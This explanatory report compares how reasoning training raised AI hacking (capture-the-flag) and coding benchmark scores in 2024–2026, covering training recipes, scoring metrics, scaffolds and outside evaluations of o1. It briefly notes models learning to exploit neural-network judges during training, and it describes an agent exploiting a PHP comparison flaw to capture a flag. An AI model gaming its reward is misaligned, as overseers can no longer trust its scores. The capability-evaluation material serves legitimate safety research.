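# Reasoning-model training and the growth of cyber and coding scores, 2024–2026

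## What reasoning training is, and how cyber and coding gains can be compared

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. OpenAI brought the method to wide attention on September 12, 2024, when it released o1-preview, and other developers followed within months. Scores on programming and hacking tests have both climbed steeply since. Developers and governments watch the hacking scores closely, because a model that finds a software weakness and turns it into a working attack can help either defenders or criminals. It is hard to tell whether reasoning training raised hacking scores faster than programming scores, more slowly, or at about the same rate, partly because the hacking scores started much lower.

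### How developers train a reasoning model

Every reasoning model starts with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). More pre-training means more text or a bigger network. Instruction tuning usually comes next. The developer collects requests with good answers and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, until its outputs resemble those answers. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the outputs.

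Reasoning training replaces the example answers and preference scores with an automatic check. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one recipe in detail. Its clearest example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that the company trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without instruction tuning. One round of this training works as follows.

1. The model receives a question, say a contest mathematics problem, and produces 16 separate attempts, each with its own chain of thought of up to 32,768 tokens.
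2. A program checks each final answer. For mathematics it compares the answer with a reference; for contest programming it runs the code against test cases. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A second reward checks only that the reasoning sits between the proper tags.
3. The training software compares each attempt with its siblings. The attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
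4. The software then changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. It did not grade the chains of thought, and it avoided using a second neural network as a judge because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges.

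The arithmetic of the third step matters for hacking tasks. Ignoring the formatting reward, if 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, it gets +3.9, which strongly reinforces the rare success. If none succeeds, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the correctness check. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as a critical challenge for training on hard questions, and notes that one popular variant discards such questions. A model that solves a type of task 2% of the time has only about a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it 33% of the time nearly always gets one.

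DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a contest mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's answers also grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, though DeepSeek never taught it to do either.

Letting a model think longer at test time differs from reasoning training because it doesn't change the weights. DeepSeek raised its score on the same exam from 77.9% to 86.7% by sampling many answers from the finished model and keeping the most common one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots separate curves for o1, one rising with training compute and the other with thinking time. In practice, a reasoning model's score normally reflects both training and thinking time. When DeepSeek doubled the permitted length of an attempt late in training, accuracy and answer length both jumped at that step.

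### A hacking task and a coding task, from start to finish

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the solver exploits a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions and uses one called MOTP ("multiple one-time password") as its worked example.

The agent, meaning the model plus the software that lets it act, starts in a container running Kali Linux, a version of Linux stocked with security tools. It is instructed to capture the flag on a certain server, and it has a copy of the website's source code with a dummy in place of the real flag. It writes a command, reads the output and writes the next command. In a successful run, it opens the login page's source and finds the username and password. It then opens the file that checks the one-time password and finds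 that it uses PHP's loose comparison operator, which converts values before comparing them, so a boolean (true or false) can pass in place of the correct password. The agent sends a login request that exploits both mistakes, the server returns the flag, and the agent submits it. An evaluator compares the submission with the stored answer and records 1 or 0.

SWE-bench tasks come from ordinary software maintenance. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected accepted code changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that resolved a reported issue and made at least one failing test pass. Most model developers later quoted scores on a subset described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). To create it, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and OpenAI released 500 that passed the screening.

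One of the 500 tasks involves sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it uses the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The agent gets this report and the whole codebase. With a typical scaffold (the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and a loop of actions), it searches for `kernS`, opens the file, runs the example to reproduce the crash, edits a few lines and runs the example again. The grader then applies the edit and runs tests that the agent never saw, all of which must pass. One checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression, and others check that features which worked before still work.

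The cyber and coding tasks involve much the same work: reading unfamiliar code, running commands, and working out why something failed. Both are scored automatically as pass or fail.

The coding and hacking tasks differ in the feedback they give. In the sympy task, a crash message identifies the faulty variable, and the agent can check a repair in seconds. A hacking attempt that is almost right often looks the same as a hopeless one, because the server rejects both. MOTP is easier in this respect because the agent can read the source code. The hardest task in *Cybench* took the fastest human team 24 hours and 54 minutes. It requires several separate insights about a cipher, and no model could carry out the attack even after a hint about the method.

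Hacking tasks also tend to require a series of steps that must all succeed. If five independent steps each succeed 60% of the time, the whole series succeeds about 8% of the time. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the series succeeds about 33% of the time. Software repair also involves series of steps, and finding the place to edit takes substantial searching because the average codebase has 438,000 lines and the average reference fix touches 33 of them. The two kinds of task differ in degree, but the difference is large enough to lead to opposite expectations.

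### Two opposite expectations

Reasoning training might be expected to improve hacking more than coding. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) wrote that "Planning and backtracking skills have historically been bottlenecks" in applying AI to offensive security. Reasoning training seems to teach these skills. OpenAI describes o1 as learning to break hard steps into simpler ones and to try another approach when the current one is not working.

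Some evidence for this comes from outside the developer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model, but only 2 of 32 by o1. This fits the bottleneck explanation, but loosely, because the tasks were mostly software and research work and o1 was failing at harder ones. o1 also gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for the GPT-4 model, and giving up early is a weakness when searching for vulnerabilities.

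The rival expectation is that coding should gain more, because code can be checked during training. DeepSeek's training set held 17,000 contest programming questions and 8,000 bug fixes drawn from real GitHub issues, each with unit tests. The bug-fix tasks are very nearly in the SWE-bench format. The set had no category for CTF tasks, and the closest material was some cipher puzzles among the logic problems. More coding material is easy to find. Jimenez and colleagues gathered another 19,000 issues, with their fixes, from 37 other projects for training.

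Hacking solutions can be easier to check than coding solutions. Comparing a submitted flag with the real one is almost instant, while running a repository's tests is slow. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes its modest improvement on software engineering benchmarks to long evaluation times, which limited how much reinforcement learning the company did in that area. Fast checking is more typical of contest problems than of GitHub issues. Hacking lacked a large stock of working vulnerable systems and enough early successes to learn from. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that all-or-nothing rewards are simple but sparse, and lists credit for intermediate steps as an alternative. Zhang and colleagues had already broken their CTF tasks into subtasks of that kind for evaluation. A developer that wanted to train on hacking could close much of the gap, so coding's advantage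 may last only one generation of models.

### Four ways to measure a gain

The simplest score is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt. Many hacking evaluations allow several, and report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplies the standard estimate. Run n attempts at a task, count the c that succeed, and compute

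pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the case of 200 attempts with 50 successes: pass@1 is 25%, and pass@10 comes out near 95%.

The number of attempts allowed per task, k, can affect scores more than differences between models do. OpenAI gave o1-preview 12 attempts at each CTF task, whereas SWE-bench scores are usually based on one. If a model had a 2% chance of solving each task per attempt, 12 attempts would raise the same model's score from 2% to about 22%.

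Once the scores are on the same footing, there is still the matter of subtracting them. A percentage-point gain is the new score minus the old one. A log-odds gain is

ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1−p₀)),

where p₀ is the old success rate and p₁ the new one. Here is an invented case.

| Test | Old score | New score | Percentage-point gain | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 2% | 8% | 6 | 1.45 |
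| Coding | 33% | 41% | 8 | 0.34 |

Coding scores rose more than hacking scores in percentage points, but hacking scores rose four times as much as coding scores in log-odds. Both calculations are correct. Percentage points measure how many more tasks the model now solves, while log-odds account for the fact that a score is harder to raise from near zero than from the middle of the scale.

Log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, because the formula requires the logarithm of zero or a division by zero. Analysts often add a small constant to the counts of successes and failures to avoid this, but the measured gain then depends heavily on the constant they choose. For a rise from 0 to 4 tasks out of 40, adding 0.5 gives a gain of 2.3 and adding 1 gives 1.7.

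Log-odds also magnify noise when scores are near zero. On a 40-task set, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and going from one solved task to three is a log-odds gain of 1.15, with a standard error of about 1.2 if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The coding gain in the table, on 500 tasks, would be 0.34 with a standard error of 0.13, so it is much better established despite being smaller.

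The fourth measure replaces the score with a length of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues timed people on most of 170 tasks, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted the curve

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. They found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter. So a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% might manage only 12-minute tasks at 80%, and on that curve it would still complete about 23% of four-hour tasks.

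The same formula can be rearranged to give the log-odds of success as β(ln h − ln t). If a model's horizon doubles and the slope doesn't change, the log-odds rise by the same amount on every task, which is the best argument for using them. With the slope from the example above, a success rate of 2% rises to 3.6%, a gain of under 2 points, while a rate of 33% rises to 47%, a gain of 14. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the rule holds only roughly for whole scores, but comparing points alone will tend to make progress look larger on whichever test starts nearer 50%.

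Time horizons are hard to compare between cyber and coding because human completion times are measured differently. Zhang and colleagues record how long the first winning team took in a competition. Kwa and colleagues average the times of skilled professionals who had no prior context for the task, and they found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. A one-hour hacking task and a one-hour coding task therefore need not be equally hard.

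### What a fair comparison needs

The cyber and coding gains should come from the same two models, which would ideally differ only in reasoning training. Developers rarely publish such a pair. Comparing a cyber gain from one generation of models with a coding gain from another provides very little information.

The scaffold has to stay fixed too, since changing it can move scores as much as a new model does. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo purpose-built commands for searching and editing code, and it solved 18% of a 300-task version of SWE-bench. With a plain Linux shell it solved 7.3%, or 11% when the prompt included a worked demonstration. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's score on the same set ranges from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. On hacking tasks, the same scaffold change can help one model and hurt another. In the *Cybench* experiments, a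 richer terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%.

Scaffolds differ considerably. *SWE-MILE* (2026) contrasts SWE-agent, which has special commands, with mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, and Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating. A command-line loop is the natural common scaffold because it suits both CTF tasks and GitHub issues. The SWE-bench site keeps a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for this reason. A single organisation's scores can also shift over time as its scaffold changes. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

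Token budgets should be generous and the same for both tests. Zhang and colleagues capped each response at 2,000 tokens, then had to raise the cap to 32,768 for o1-preview because it often returned nothing under the lower one. A low cap puts reasoning models at a disadvantage even when it applies to every model, because they use many tokens before answering. If the cap limits a model on hacking tasks but not on coding tasks, it distorts the comparison.

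Refusals lower only the cyber scores. A model that declines to attack a server scores zero on that task, just as if it had failed, but safety training doesn't make models refuse to fix bugs in sympy. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that they were assessing a system's vulnerabilities, only two Claude models still refused, and rarely. OpenAI tests versions of its models without the extra safety training alongside the versions it intends to launch. Where a developer publishes scores for both, the score for the version without that training is the better guide to what the model can do.

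The tasks should also be new to the model. SWE-bench issues and their fixes are public on GitHub. OpenAI warned of contamination when it released the Verified set, and later reported signs of it in its own models in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. CTF solutions also circulate online. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a Claude 3 model beat the median human score on a 2022 university CTF final but scored zero on the 2023 final, which took place after the model's training data ended.

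### Where the scores stood in mid-2024

Before o1-preview, the strongest widely available models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On *Cybench*, with one attempt per task and no hints, GPT-4o solved 5 of 40 tasks (12.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 (17.5%). Neither solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. In August 2024, OpenAI measured GPT-4o at 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, using the Agentless scaffold.

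These figures don't follow the rule about scaffolds, since a fixed pipeline produced the coding score and an open-ended loop of at most 15 actions produced the hacking score. They still set the scale for what follows. Starting from GPT-4o's scores, a 10-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is the same size in log-odds as a rise on *Cybench* from 12.5% to about 18%, which is two more flags.

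## o1, autumn 2024: OpenAI's results and the first outside tests

The system card for o1-preview, the safety document OpenAI released with the model, reported both CTF and SWE-bench Verified scores. Compared with GPT-4o, o1-preview gained more on hacking than on GitHub issues by most measures. That comparison is weak because OpenAI changed its CTF tests between the two models. It changed them again before releasing the full o1 in December. Outside testers ran their own hacking tasks, and their results ranged from a large gain to a small loss.

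### OpenAI's September tests

OpenAI's CTF suite held more than a hundred competition challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional levels. They covered web applications, reverse engineering, cryptography, attacks on running programs and miscellaneous tasks. For the upper two levels, an in-house security expert kept only tasks that required chaining at least two exploitation steps and that nobody could solve by pasting in a textbook example. The model worked in Kali Linux with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. A task counted as solved if any of 12 attempts recovered the flag.

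OpenAI ran most of its tests on a near-final version of o1-preview, which solved 26.7% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. The released version solved 43.0% of the high-school tasks and 7.3% of the professional ones, but still none of the collegiate ones.

The model solved professional tasks but no collegiate ones. OpenAI explains this odd result by saying that the professional tier was much larger and more varied, and that most of the solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was supposed to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple one worked. In one attempt at another task, the model recovered the flag by a route that OpenAI had not intended. These shortcuts were still working attacks, but they make the tier names a poor guide to how hard the solved tasks were.

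OpenAI did not state GPT-4o's scores in the text of the o1 card, so the baseline here comes from its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In that earlier test, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 CTF tasks, with 10 attempts per task and up to 30 rounds of tool use. GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school tasks, 0% of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones.

| Test | GPT-4o | Final o1-preview | Percentage-point gain | Log-odds gain |
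|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school CTF | 19% | 43.0% | 24.0 | 1.17 |
| Collegiate CTF | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |
| Professional CTF | 1% | 7.3% | 6.3 | 2.05 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 41.4% | 8.2 | 0.35 |

The gain on high-school-level hacking challenges was about three times the gain on SWE-bench Verified, in both percentage points and log-odds. The gain on professional-level challenges was smaller than the SWE-bench Verified gain in percentage points but nearly six times as large in log-odds. GPT-4o's professional-level score of 1% is rounded, and at such low scores rounding has a large effect on log-odds. The professional-level gain would be 1.64 in log-odds if GPT-4o's true score was 1.5%, and 2.75 if it was 0.5%.

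Part of the CTF gains also comes from differences in testing. o1-preview had two more attempts per task than GPT-4o, while the SWE-bench scores count single attempts. As a rough correction, if every task in a tier were equally hard, GPT-4o's 19% in 10 attempts would imply a 2.1% chance per attempt, and o1-preview's 43.0% in 12 attempts would imply 4.6%. That is a log-odds gain of 0.81 per attempt, and the same calculation for the professional tier gives 1.84. Both are still well above 0.35. No such correction is possible for the doubled limit on tool use or the different mix of tasks.

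In its coding tests, OpenAI used the Agentless scaffold for both GPT-4o and the o1 models and allowed up to five tries to produce a candidate patch. It tested GPT-4o on all 500 tasks but, because of technical problems, tested the o1 models on only 477. The near-final o1-preview scored 28.4%, below GPT-4o. A version without the extra safety training scored 38.4%, and the released version scored 41.4%.

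The final version scored 13 points higher than the near-final version on SWE-bench Verified, a larger gap than the one between GPT-4o and the final version. It also scored 16 points higher on high-school CTF tasks. OpenAI did not explain what changed. The two versions presumably shared most of their reasoning training, which suggests that late adjustments to a model can move these scores as much as reasoning training does. Even the near-final version improved more on hacking than on software engineering. Compared with GPT-4o, it scored 7.7 points higher on high-school CTF tasks and 1.5 points higher on professional ones, but 4.8 points lower on SWE-bench Verified.

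### What the models had not learned to do

OpenAI had not trained o1-preview or the smaller o1-mini to use code-execution or file-editing tools, so it chose Agentless for the coding test, a fixed pipeline in which the model never has to operate a terminal. The CTF test, however, required the model to issue commands, read the results and carry on for dozens of rounds.

This weakness probably held the hacking scores down more than the coding scores. OpenAI reports in the card that METR, the evaluation non-profit, found the same weakness when it tested the models before release. With a basic scaffold, o1-preview struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and it did worse than public models on METR's multi-step tasks. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having the agent choose among several options at each step, and o1-preview matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same changes had smaller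 and mixed effects on other models. METR judged that few of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model.

OpenAI's notes on how the models failed give some support to the idea that reasoning training helps with planning and backtracking. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o "often" failed to switch strategy when its first one did not work, and that o1-preview and o1-mini "sometimes" failed to switch. It also found the o1 models better at breaking a task into parts and revising their plans. But they often had good insights and executed them poorly, as one would expect of a model that reasons well and handles a terminal badly. These are impressions from transcripts, and OpenAI gave no counts.

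### Contest programming gained far more than software repair

OpenAI simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, allowing 10 submissions per problem, and reported the results in its launch post. GPT-4o earned an Elo rating of 808, better than 11% of human competitors. o1-preview reached 1,258 (62nd percentile), and the still unreleased o1 reached 1,673 (89th percentile).

A player rated d Elo points above an opponent has odds of winning of 10^(d/400), so gaining d points raises the log-odds of beating any given opponent by d × ln(10)/400. On Codeforces, the 450-point gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview is therefore 2.59 in log-odds, and the 865-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 is 4.98. These figures are only roughly comparable with the others, because beating an opponent is not quite the same as solving a task. In log-odds, o1-preview's gain on Codeforces was about seven times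 its gain on SWE-bench Verified.

An outside result points the same way. The website *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, which compiles evidence comparing o1 with earlier models, lists a rise from 11.2% to 33.88% on problems from USACO, the American school programming olympiad. The gain is 1.40 in log-odds, although the baseline was GPT-4, not GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own tests, a version of o1-preview without the extra safety training beat GPT-4o by 15 points on single attempts at coding questions from the company's research-engineer interviews, though there were only 18 questions.

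Differences between the tasks may explain why contest coding improved so much more than fixing GitHub issues. A contest problem fits in one prompt, and the model can answer it with a short program written without tools. Contest answers are also quicker to check during training. To fix a GitHub issue, the model has to find the right few lines in a large codebase, and under Agentless it can't run anything to test its fix.

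OpenAI also trained o1 further on programming, and the resulting model reached a Codeforces rating of 1,807, ahead of 93% of competitors. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. Picking those submissions at random would have earned 156, so a good part of the score came from generating many programs and selecting well. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. Generating and selecting from many programs helps less in software repair, because the grading tests are hidden.

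Whether hacking scores rose more than coding scores in September 2024 depends heavily on the coding benchmark. OpenAI's CTF gains of 1.17 and 2.05 were larger than the gain on SWE-bench Verified (0.35) but smaller than the gain on Codeforces (2.59).

### December: a new method and a disappointing o1

OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5, 2024, with its own system card. It tested a near-final version of the model on the CTF tasks and retested o1-preview, this time using the released version.

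| Test | o1-preview, September card | o1-preview, December card | o1, December card |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school CTF | 43.0% | 50% | 46.0% |
| Collegiate CTF | 0% | 25% | 13.0% |
| Professional CTF | 7.3% | 16% | 13.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.4% | 41.3% | 40.9% |

The first two columns describe the same model. OpenAI called the differences slight and attributed them to an updated evaluation method, but a change from 0% to 25% is hard to call slight. The professional score rose by 8.7 points, more than the 6.3 points that had separated o1-preview from GPT-4o. In log-odds, the change was 0.88 on the professional tier and 0.28 on the high-school tier. OpenAI did not describe the update, and the limits it published were still 12 attempts and up to 60 rounds of tool use.

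The difference between GPT-4o's 1% and o1-preview's 16% is therefore not a reliable measure of the gain from reasoning training. The coding score moved by only 0.1 points, although OpenAI had changed some details of that test too. The coding test's fixed pipeline seems to have been much less sensitive to such details than the open-ended hacking loop.

o1 then failed to beat its own preview on any tier. It lost 4 points on high-school tasks, 12 on collegiate tasks and 3 on professional tasks. OpenAI's explanation was that o1-preview followed instructions better. This is plausible for a test in which the model has to produce properly formed commands round after round. The pattern elsewhere in the card fits as well. On MLE-bench, where an agent builds machine-learning models for data-science competitions, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions when it had 10 attempts,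 and o1 was 13 points behind.

On SWE-bench Verified, the two models scored almost the same. Agentless demands less instruction-following, and the scoring was also more forgiving. OpenAI averaged success over the attempts that produced a non-empty patch, and counted a task as failed for lack of a patch only if no attempt produced one. A model that sometimes got the output format wrong therefore lost little on coding, while on a CTF task each such mistake used up one of its rounds.

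The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the card within days in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, mainly because OpenAI had tested an earlier checkpoint than the one it released. He quoted an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, who said that the tested checkpoint "does not follow instructions as well" and that the released o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way. Mowshowitz called the cybersecurity result completely obsolete. He also strongly suspected that the hacking and autonomy tests had failed to bring out some of the model's abilities.

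Mowshowitz's evidence for under-elicitation came from METR's test of o1, which used multi-step tasks rather than hacking alone. METR attributed about 70% of the observed failures to likely spurious causes, such as incorrect use of the supplied tools, even after tailoring the scaffold. With that scaffold, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours per task. Mowshowitz assumed that METR had the final o1, but according to OpenAI's card it had an earlier checkpoint. If anything, this helps his argument, because it means good scaffolding could get strong results from an unfinished model.

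OpenAI described its results as a lower bound and wrote that other scaffolds, longer runs or more fine-tuning might bring out more capability. That makes the December scores nearly useless for judging whether the extra training between o1-preview and o1 improved hacking, since a difference in how well the models followed instructions obscured any improvement.

### Cybench: no gain, then a small one

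In the September system card, OpenAI reported its own results on private tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested o1-preview on *Cybench*, a public benchmark, allowing one attempt per task and at most 15 actions, as they had for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffold kept only each model's last three responses and their outputs in its context, and limited input to 6,000 tokens.

o1-preview solved four tasks (10.0%), compared with five for GPT-4o and seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against GPT-4o, this is a log-odds change of −0.25 with a standard error of about 0.7. In other words, one flag separated the two models and the result is compatible with a sizeable gain or a sizeable loss. It does not fit comfortably with the 24-point rise that OpenAI found on high-school tasks, but neither does it contradict the much smaller rise on professional ones.

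The researchers also scored the models on subtasks, which are questions that lead step by step to the flag, and allowed five actions for each. o1-preview had the highest average of the eight models, 46.8%, compared with 43.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28.7% for GPT-4o. But on the last subtask, capturing the flag itself, it scored only 10.0%, compared with 17.5% for GPT-4o. o1-preview answered questions about a vulnerable system well but rarely completed the attack, much as OpenAI had observed.

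The scaffold may have hidden part of the benefit of reasoning training. It prompted every model to write a reflection, a plan and a thought before each command, so the older models also reasoned in writing. It also kept only three rounds in memory, so models could make only limited use of a long chain of earlier work.

Princeton HAL, a university group that reruns agent benchmarks, later tested o1-preview with a better setup. Its *Cybench Leaderboard* lists o1-preview at 20%, twice its original score, which gives some idea of how much the setup mattered. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, also scored 20%, and its run cost about $13, compared with about $118 for o1-preview. Each score comes from a single run.

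*Reasoning Model Evaluations* lists the hacking benchmark *Cybench* under "No Improvement". That result looks less unusual alongside the paper's other entries. On GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing and other tools, o1-mini scored only 2 points above GPT-4o and 21 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On CORE-Bench, in which an agent tries to reproduce published computational results, it scored 24.4% and Claude scored 37.8%. By contrast, scores improved on nearly all the self-contained tests, such as mathematics and contest programming.

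This suggests that the more important divide in late 2024 was between tasks that fit in a prompt and tasks that need a long series of tool calls. *Cybench* is in the second group, and SWE-bench Verified under Agentless falls in between.

There are exceptions. Cognition Labs, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported that o1 models improved its agent's results on a private benchmark. In the Turing Institute's test of automated software exploitation, o1-preview had the highest success rate of the models tested, 64.71%. The second result also shows that performance varies across hacking tasks, as it does across coding tasks. The list comes with a warning that researchers tend to test where they expect improvement and may not report failures.

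### The joint government test of o1

In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published *OpenAI o1*, the most careful outside test of that season (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had early access to o1 and soon saw that it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They ran their tests on a development set, used the results to adjust prompts and add simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and then ran everything again. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had neglected this kind of effort. The version the institutes tested also did not have all the safeguards planned for release, so refusals should have been less of a problem.

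US AISI ran *Cybench* with a simple agent loop. The agent could use a Linux shell, Python, file-editing commands and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software. It had 10 attempts at each task, with up to 100 messages per attempt, compared with 15 actions in the original experiment. US AISI also fixed bugs in some of the challenges.

| Test | o1 | Best reference model | Log-odds difference |
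|---|---|---|---|
| *Cybench*, pass@1 (US AISI) | 35% | 30% | 0.23 |
| *Cybench*, pass@10 (US AISI) | 45% | 35% | 0.42 |
| "Technical non-expert" tasks, pass@10 (UK AISI) | 79% | 90% | −0.87 |
| "Cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, pass@10 (UK AISI) | 46% | 46% | 0 |

On *Cybench*, o1 solved 18 tasks in 10 attempts, and the best reference model solved 14. By the institutes' formula, each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so o1's 10-point lead is only weak evidence that it is better at these tasks.

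o1's score rose only from 35% at pass@1 to 45% at pass@10. If o1 had had a 35% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved nearly 99% of them within 10 attempts. Instead, it solved most tasks either reliably or almost never, so extra attempts rarely helped. This suggests that, for reasonably strong models, scores from tests with different numbers of attempts can still be roughly compared.

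UK AISI tested o1 on its own set of 47 challenges, 15 from public sources and 32 privately developed, which experts rated for difficulty. o1 did worse than the best reference model on the easier tasks and tied with it on the apprentice tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later defined an apprentice as someone with less than a year of experience.

The comparison with the "best reference model" is hard on o1, because the top score among several noisy scores is partly luck. The reference models across the whole exercise were GPT-4o, o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against GPT-4o alone, o1 would have done at least as well as the table suggests. But if reasoning training had transformed hacking ability by late 2024, a well-supported o1 should have beaten the best older model more clearly. Mowshowitz was probably right that OpenAI's test understated o1's hacking ability,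 though these results give little sign that it did so by a large margin.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 scored below its predecessor on every CTF tier, but in US AISI's tests it scored above every reference model that US AISI ran on *Cybench*. The institutes' repairs to the agent are a likely reason for the difference, although the tasks also differed.

The exercise included software and AI development tasks, for which US AISI used MLAgentBench. In this benchmark, an agent works on machine-learning problems and receives a normalised score. This work is quite different from fixing a reported bug, as in SWE-bench, so the exercise doesn't provide a second SWE-bench result alongside the *Cybench* one.

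### How much the scaffold could do: Palisade's study

The clearest comparison between a better model and a better scaffold came from *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The team used InterCode-CTF, a public set of 100 tasks from a practice site for high-school students. They dropped 15 tasks that had broken answers or needed unavailable websites or images, leaving 85.

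Testing began with a bare scaffold in which the model had 10 actions, could see its last five actions with their outputs, and received only the first 500 characters of each output. The results below are from one attempt per task.

| Model | Tasks solved, one attempt | Tasks solved, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 of 85 (30%) | 43 of 85 (50%) |
| GPT-4 | 40 of 85 (47%) | 53 of 85 (62%) |
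| o1-preview | 49 of 85 (57%) | not run, because of cost |

This is the cleanest evidence from 2024 that a reasoning model could be much better at hacking, because all three models used the same scaffold and attempted the same tasks. o1-preview scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o, a difference of 1.13 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.32. OpenAI had found almost exactly the same gain on its own high-school tier. o1-preview also solved more tasks in one attempt than GPT-4o did in ten, so extra tries alone don't explain its advantage.

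The older GPT-4 easily beat GPT-4o and trailed o1-preview by only 0.43 in log-odds. GPT-4o seems to have been unusually bad at working in this scaffold, which makes every gain measured from it look bigger.

The researchers then kept GPT-4o as the model and improved the scaffold. They gave the model the full history of its actions, 12 turns, more security tools and a strict output format that stopped it from sending malformed commands. They also switched to ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes out a thought before each action. A 10-turn version of this agent solved 83% of the tasks, up from 30%. In log-odds, that is a gain of about 2.4, twice the gain from replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview.

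The best agent solved 81 tasks, or 95%. It had 30 turns and five attempts, and ran on GPT-4o except for one step, in which o1-preview wrote a plan. Turtayev and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to see what mattered.

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan at all | 78 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
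| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No strict output format | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini does the work instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

The agent solved two fewer tasks without the reasoning model and eight fewer without the strict output format. The two-task difference is limited evidence about o1-preview, because an agent that already solves 79 of 85 tasks has little room to improve. The tasks were also easy. Zhang and colleagues note that InterCode-CTF's creators took an average of three and a half minutes to solve each one.

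The researchers concluded that the models' training data had probably included part of the challenge set. When they told their agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. They could not determine how much contamination contributed to the results. It would raise all the scores, but it can't easily explain why the same GPT-4o model's score rose from 30% to 83% when its scaffold changed.

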